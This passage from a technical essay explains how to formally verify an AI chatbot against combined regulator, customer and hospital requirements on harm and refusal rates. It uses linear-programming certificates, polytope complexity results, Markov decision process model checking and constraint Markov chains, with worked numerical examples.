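For the chatbot, one such action is to route requests with a filter instead of assigning conversations at random. The developer sends flagged requests to the cautious version and the rest to the permissive one. Suppose the filter flags 90% of risky prompts and 5% of harmless requests. If each version's rates are the same for flagged and unflagged requests, the harm rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.9% = 0.18%, and the refusal rate is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 3% = 3.6%. These rates satisfy the safety team, the customer and the regulator.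 The risky prompts that the filter misses may well be the ones that the permissive version handles worst, but the harm rate would stay within the regulator's cap even if that version did harm on 2% of them, more than twice its average rate.

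## Verifying a system against the pooled specification

Once the stakeholders have settled on a pooled specification, the developer has to show that the chatbot meets it. As with a single acceptable set, the chatbot passes if the specification contains its whole belief set, meaning every distribution the world model allows.

A linear requirement caps an average loss. If outcome *j* has a loss of *a*ⱼ and the cap is *b*, every distribution in the belief set meets the requirement as long as the worst one does. The verifier therefore computes

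max over *p* in the belief set of Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*p*ⱼ

and compares the result with *b*. If the belief set has straight sides, this is a linear program, so a specification with ten linear requirements takes ten linear programs.

### A worked check and its certificates

Suppose tests of the chatbot and an analysis of its filter support three bounds:

- **Refusal bound:** refused ≤ 0.09
- **Harm bound:** harmful ≤ 0.012
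- **Filter bound:** refused + 10 × harmful ≤ 0.17

Filter settings that let more harm through also refuse fewer requests, and the filter bound reflects this trade-off. The belief set is then a pentagon near the "helpful" corner of the triangle. The table compares this set with the requirements of the regulator, the customer and the hospital.

| Stakeholder | Requirement | Worst case in the belief set | Certificate |
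| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | harmful ≤ 0.02 | 0.012 | 1 × harm bound |
| Customer | refused ≤ 0.10 | 0.09 | 1 × refusal bound |
| Hospital | 5 × refused + 100 × harmful ≤ 1.5 | 1.45 | 5 × filter bound + 50 × harm bound |

The regulator's and the customer's rows are obvious, but the hospital's isn't. The refusal and harm bounds by themselves would allow an average loss of 5 × 0.09 + 100 × 0.012 = 1.65, which is too high. With the filter bound, we can write the hospital's loss as

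5 × (refused + 10 × harmful) + 50 × harmful ≤ 5 × 0.17 + 50 × 0.012 = 1.45.

The multipliers 5 and 50 are a certificate that the belief set meets the requirement. Finding them takes a linear program, but anyone can check the sum by hand without trusting the software. They solve the *dual* program, and most solvers return them along with the answer. Duality guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the belief set is nonempty and meets the requirement. When no distribution satisfies every stakeholder, similar weights can prove it.

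If the chatbot fails verification, the certificate is a single distribution. For example, if the hospital lowered its cap to 1.4, the verifier could give (0.938, 0.05, 0.012), which meets all three bounds but has an average loss of 1.45.

An empty belief set would pass every check, so a checking program should also ask for one distribution that meets every bound.

### One stakeholder at a time

A belief set lies inside an intersection exactly when it lies inside each of the intersecting sets, so the regulator, the customer and the hospital can each run their own check, and nobody has to compute the pooled set. The hospital can keep its loss figures private. If the regulator later changes its cap, only the regulator has to repeat its check.

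The stakeholders have to use the same belief set, because otherwise they might approve the chatbot based on incompatible predictions. Outsiders can't audit requirements that stakeholders keep secret. A hospital that rejects the chatbot can still give the developer the failing distribution, which identifies the case to rule out and reveals little about the hospital's losses.

Verification can also be split by expert if the belief set is the convex hull of several experts' sets. With convex requirements, the chatbot passes if each expert's set passes each stakeholder's check. Five experts and 20 linear requirements would require solving 100 small linear programs.

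Specifications based on a union or a quota don't divide in this way. In the earlier example, a new filter is either strict, with 20% refusals and no harm, or lax, with 5% refusals and 4% harm. The regulator accepts only the strict version and the customer accepts only the lax one. If approval by either is enough, the chatbot passes in both cases, but neither stakeholder can certify it alone because each rejects one of the two versions. The result also depends on whether the belief set includes mixtures. A 40% chance that the filter is strict gives an average of 11% refusals and 2.4% harm, which both stakeholders reject.

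To check a union, the verifier looks for a distribution in the belief set that every stakeholder rejects. If each stakeholder has one linear requirement, this takes a single linear program. If each has several, the verifier has to consider every combination of one broken requirement per stakeholder. Ten stakeholders with five requirements each give 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, combinations. Quotas can also create many cases. With 20 stakeholders who have one requirement each and a quota of 11, the chatbot fails if any ten of them reject the same distribution, and there are 184,756 groups of ten. Good software can often skip most of these cases, but this is not guaranteed.

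### Storing a set by its inequalities or its corners

A program can store a straight-sided set, or *polytope*, as a list of inequalities or as a list of corners. One list can be much longer than the other. For example, the set of distributions over 30 outcomes in which no outcome has a probability above 10% can be described by 60 inequalities, but it has about 30 million corners, one for each way of choosing ten outcomes to have a probability of 10% each.

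The choice determines which operations are cheap:

| Operation | Sets stored as inequalities | Sets stored as corners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test whether a distribution belongs to a set | Substitute it into each inequality | One linear program |
| Find the highest average loss in a set | One linear program | Compare the corners |
| Test whether one set contains another | One linear program per inequality | One linear program per corner |
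| Intersect two sets | Join the lists | NP-hard |
| Take the convex hull of two sets | NP-hard | Join the lists |
| Average two sets | NP-hard | Average each pair of corners |

The NP-hard entries come from Tiwary (2008), *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes*, and concern writing out the result in the same form as the input. The result can be exponentially long, but Tiwary proves that no polynomial-time method exists even when running time is measured relative to the length of the output, unless P = NP.

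The proof for averages uses horizontal slices through a solid. The slice halfway between two others is their average exactly when the solid has no corner at a height between them. A fast method for averaging sets would therefore give a fast way to check whether a list of a solid's corners is complete. Earlier work proved that this check is NP-hard for solids that may extend to infinity.

The inclusion check is hard when the belief set is given as a list of inequalities and the specification as a list of corners. Freund and Orlin (1985) proved in *On the Complexity of Four Polyhedral Set Containment Problems* that this case is co-NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no efficient method can find a distribution that breaks the specification whenever one exists. If the belief set is instead given by its corners and the specification by inequalities, the check is trivial, because one only has to substitute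 each corner into each inequality.

Their proof starts with an *n*-dimensional cube and slices parts of it off with flat cuts. Deciding whether any of the cube's original corners survives is NP-complete, because each corner represents a different combination of *n* yes-or-no choices. A second shape contains the whole cube except for a tiny tip at each corner. What remains of the cube lies inside this shape exactly when the cuts have removed every corner, so a fast inclusion check would also quickly decide whether any corner survives. The second shape has only 2*n* corners but 2ⁿ flat sides. With *n* = 30, that is 60 corners and more than a billion sides, so converting it to inequalities would not help.

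These results matter mainly when there are many outcomes; with three, one can do the check on paper. *Polytope containment*, a summary of known results on the problem, notes that the check takes polynomial time if the dimension is fixed, because a program can then list the belief set's corners.

### Checking membership of a convex hull

A developer can use the hull rule without writing out the hull's inequalities. *Projection, Lifting and Extended Formulation in Integer and Combinatorial Optimization* (Balas, 2005) describes the hull with extra variables instead. A distribution *p* belongs to the hull of two stakeholders' sets if it is a mixture λ*p*₁ + (1 − λ)*p*₂, where the first stakeholder accepts *p*₁ and the second accepts *p*₂. This condition isn't linear, because it multiplies the unknown λ by the unknown *p*₁ and *p*₂. It becomes linear if we set *y* = λ*p*₁ and *z* = (1 − λ)*p*₂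 and scale the first stakeholder's limits by λ and the second's by 1 − λ.

For the regulator, who caps harm at 2%, and the more careful customer, who caps refusals at 10% and harm at 5%, the conditions are:

- *p* = *y* + *z*, with no negative entries in *y* or *z*.
- The entries of *y* add up to λ, and those of *z* add up to 1 − λ.
- In *y*, harmful ≤ 0.02λ.
- In *z*, refused ≤ 0.10(1 − λ) and harmful ≤ 0.05(1 − λ).

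The distribution (0.47, 0.50, 0.03) satisfies the conditions with λ = 0.5, *y* = (0.04, 0.45, 0.01) and *z* = (0.43, 0.05, 0.02), so it is in the hull even though both stakeholders reject it. If λ must be either 0 or 1, the same conditions describe the plain union.

To prove that a distribution is outside the hull, one needs a linear limit that it breaks but that every distribution in every stakeholder's set meets. One such limit is 3 × refused + 88 × harmful ≤ 4.7. The customer's caps imply it because 3 × 0.10 + 88 × 0.05 = 4.7. The regulator's set implies it because 85 × harmful is at most 1.7 and 3 × (refused + harmful) is at most 3. The distribution (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) gives 5.9, so it is outside the hull. Balas shows that every linear limit that holds on a hull can be derived by applying multipliers like these to each set's own limits, so each stakeholder can separately confirm what a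 hull specification guarantees.

The extra variables make the description much shorter. If the two sets have *f*₁ and *f*₂ inequalities in *d* dimensions, Balas's description needs *f*₁ + *f*₂ + 2 inequalities and *d* + 1 extra variables. In *Balas formulation for the union of polytopes is optimal*, Conforti, Di Summa and Faenza (2017) construct pairs of sets with (*d* − 1)² inequalities each. Without extra variables, the number of inequalities needed to describe their hull grows like *d* to a power proportional to *d*. With *d* = 21, each set has 400 inequalities, and Balas's description needs only 802. Conforti, Di Summa and Faenza also prove that no description of polynomial length can always use far fewer extra variables, and that allowing an approximate hull barely reduces the number needed.

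This description gives an efficient test for one distribution, or for a belief set stored as corners, but not for a belief set stored as inequalities. Each stakeholder could accept just one distribution, so the hull of many stakeholders' sets can have any list of corners, and Freund and Orlin proved that the check is hard in that case. A group that pools by hull or by average should therefore ask its modellers for the belief set's corners. A group that pools by intersection can use either corners or inequalities, whichever list is shorter.

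### Systems that choose actions over time

So far, the world model has been a list of bounds on the outcome distribution. For a system that acts repeatedly, modellers often use a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A policy chooses the actions, possibly at random.

Suppose a screening tool flags 20% of requests. The chatbot answers every unflagged request, and 0.5% of those answers are harmful. It may answer or refuse a flagged request, and 13% of answers to flagged requests are harmful. If it answers everything, the overall harm rate is 3%, which the regulator rejects. If it refuses every flagged request, the harm rate is 0.4%, but the customer rejects the 20% refusal rate. If it refuses a random 45% of flagged requests, it refuses 9% of all requests and the harm rate is 1.83%.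 The regulator and the customer both accept these rates.

*Multi-objective model checking* checks several such limits at once. Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of checking whether a system can have at least a 90% chance of reaching its goal while keeping the chance of an error to 20% or less. They derive certificates from Farkas' lemma, a theorem that a list of linear conditions has no solution exactly when a related list has one.

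When a suitable policy exists, its certificate is a list of how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state. For the chatbot, these frequencies per request are 0.80 for answering an unflagged request, 0.09 for refusing a flagged one and 0.11 for answering a flagged one. A checker confirms three things:

- The frequencies fit the model. The two for flagged requests add up to 0.20, which is how often the tool flags a request.
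- Refusals have a probability of 0.09, within the customer's 0.10.
- Harm has a probability of 0.80 × 0.005 + 0.11 × 0.13 = 0.0183, within the regulator's 0.02.

A description of the policy would be less convenient evidence, because the checker would have to compute these probabilities from it. In larger models, the policy may also need a memory that grows exponentially, because its best action can depend on which relevant events have already happened.

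Knowing that a good policy exists helps a designer, but it may not be enough for a verifier. If a neural network makes the choices and nobody can predict them, the verifier has to show that *every* policy meets every limit. The verifier can check this separately for each stakeholder. The chatbot fails both checks, since some policies have a 3% harm rate and others a 20% refusal rate. A search for one good policy has to consider all the stakeholders together, because the policy that satisfies the regulator may differ from the one that satisfies the customer.

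A system meets a union specification if every policy meets at least one limit, as the chatbot's policies do. For every policy, harmful + 0.13 × refused = 0.03. A policy that broke both limits would have a total above 0.02 + 0.13 × 0.10 = 0.033, so no policy can break both. This certificate covers all policies, even though some break the regulator's limit and others break the customer's.

Certificates are valuable here because the programs that check such models are complicated and have had bugs. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, extend the method to requirements on behaviour that never ends, such as that a person eventually reviews every alarm. Their procedure has three steps:

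1. Add an automaton for each requirement, which records the relevant parts of the history as the system runs.
2. Find the groups of states in which the system can stay forever, and determine which combinations of requirements it can satisfy there.
3. Collapse each such group into a single state, which leaves a question about the probability of reaching certain states.

Baier and colleagues provide certificates for these steps and a program, built on the model checker Storm, that computes the certificates. The second step considers every combination of requirements, so ten requirements give 1,024 combinations. A company with a thousand customers shouldn't give each customer a separate automaton. Many of their limits will probably concern the same few events, and the model needs to track each event only once.

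The program can also search for a small *witnessing subsystem*, a part of the model that satisfies or violates the requirements by itself. A developer whose system fails can then examine a few states instead of the whole model.

### Steering towards the specification

A developer can also build the specification into the planner. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give an agent a convex target set for its expected totals. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. Limits on the probabilities of events are a special case, so the regulator's and the customer's caps define a rectangular target of up to 2% harm and 10% refusals.

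The agent breaks its target down as events occur. Suppose the chatbot aims for 9% refusals and 1.83% harm. Its target becomes no refusals and 0.5% harm if the tool doesn't flag a request, and 45% refusals and 7.15% harm if it does. These targets average to the original 9% and 1.83% when weighted by how often the tool flags a request.

In larger problems, the exact set of achievable totals can have a complicated shape, so the planner uses a simplex instead. With *d* quantities to control, it chooses *d* + 1 fixed policies, and the simplex contains the results that mixtures of them can achieve. At each step, the planner shifts and shrinks the remaining target to keep it inside this simplex, then picks probabilities for the next action that keep the expected total inside the target. Apart from the search for suitable fixed policies, preparation time grows linearly with the number of possible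 transitions. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long that search takes, but in their simulations the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to *d*.

Like Dalrymple and colleagues, they use a set so that the agent doesn't have to maximize a score. A target set usually leaves several acceptable actions, and the agent can choose among them by other criteria, such as staying close to what a person would do or avoiding states from which it could cause great disorder.

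The guarantee covers only averages. A 7.15% harm rate after a flag is consistent with the regulator's overall cap, so the group would still need conditional ceilings to protect users whose requests the tool flags. The method also requires a finite model with known probabilities, in which the system never returns to an earlier state. A chatbot with a maximum conversation length can avoid repeating states if the model counts turns, but few developers will know all the probabilities.

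### Specifications of whole processes

A stakeholder may want to constrain each step of a process instead of its final outcome. In *Specification theories for probabilistic systems*, Pedersen (2011) sets out what a formal language for such requirements should provide. It should define when a system satisfies a specification and when one specification *refines* another, meaning that every system that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. It should also have a *conjunction*, which combines two specifications into one that a system satisfies exactly when it satisfies both. This is the intersection rule applied to processes, and here too there may be no system that satisfies the combined specification.

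Refinement lets a developer work in stages. A team could aim for at most 1% harm and 8% refusals, prove once that this target refines the pooled specification, and test later versions only against the simpler target.

An *interval Markov chain* gives a minimum and a maximum probability for each move from one state to the next. It is the obvious language for the pooled specification, but *New results for Constraint Markov Chains* (2012) proves that the conjunction of two interval Markov chains isn't always an interval Markov chain. One reason is that a stakeholder's limit can apply to a sum of probabilities. Suppose one stakeholder caps unhelpful replies at 10% across all topics, and another caps medical replies at 30%, whether helpful or not. The combined specification has to distinguish unhelpful medical replies from other unhelpful replies. Giving each class its own 10% cap would allow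 20% unhelpful replies in total, while giving each a 5% cap would wrongly reject a chatbot with 8% unhelpful medical replies and 1% other unhelpful replies.

*Constraint Markov chains* solve this by allowing general constraints on the probabilities, including limits on sums. According to *Constraint Markov Chains*, linear constraints are enough for conjunction, but connecting separate components requires polynomial ones. For example, if a filter misses a share *x* of harmful replies and a reviewer independently misses a share *y*, a share *xy* gets past both. A limit on that product isn't linear in *x* and *y*, so a linear program can't check it directly. The tool in *New results for Constraint Markov Chains* uses general methods for solving inequalities over the real numbers, which tend to be much slower than linear programming.

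Under some assumptions, a program can replace a constraint Markov chain with a simpler interval Markov chain that allows everything the original did and possibly more. This is safe for the world model, because a larger belief set only makes the test harder to pass. The same simplification could let an unacceptable system pass if it were applied to the requirements.

### Errors that the check cannot find

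Every certificate depends on the bounds it assumes. The hospital's cap is 1.5 and the worst case is 1.45, which leaves a margin of 0.05. The multipliers show how quickly an error in each bound would use up that margin. The multiplier for the harm bound is 50, so the proof fails if the true limit on harm exceeds the assumed 1.2% by more than 0.05/50 = 0.001, which would put it above 1.3%. The multiplier for the filter bound is 5, so that bound could be off by up to 0.01. The developer should therefore spend more effort on measuring harm than on refining the analysis of the filter.

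This calculation doesn't cover effects that the model omits. If no outcome in the model represents a leak of patients' records, the chatbot can pass every check however often it leaks them. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate what might happen. This caution will cause more safe systems to fail the checks.

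The requirements can be wrong too. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that it is hard to avoid a substantial gap between what people specify and what they intend. Suppose the hospital meant to count a refusal as a loss of 10 but typed 5. With the intended value, the chatbot's worst average loss is 1.7, above the cap of 1.5, yet the certificate is still mathematically correct for the mistyped requirement.

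Someone could catch this mistake by showing the hospital a few distributions that its written requirement permits and asking whether it would accept them. The hospital would object because the mistyped version permits 25% refusals as long as there is no harm, while the intended version permits at most 15%.
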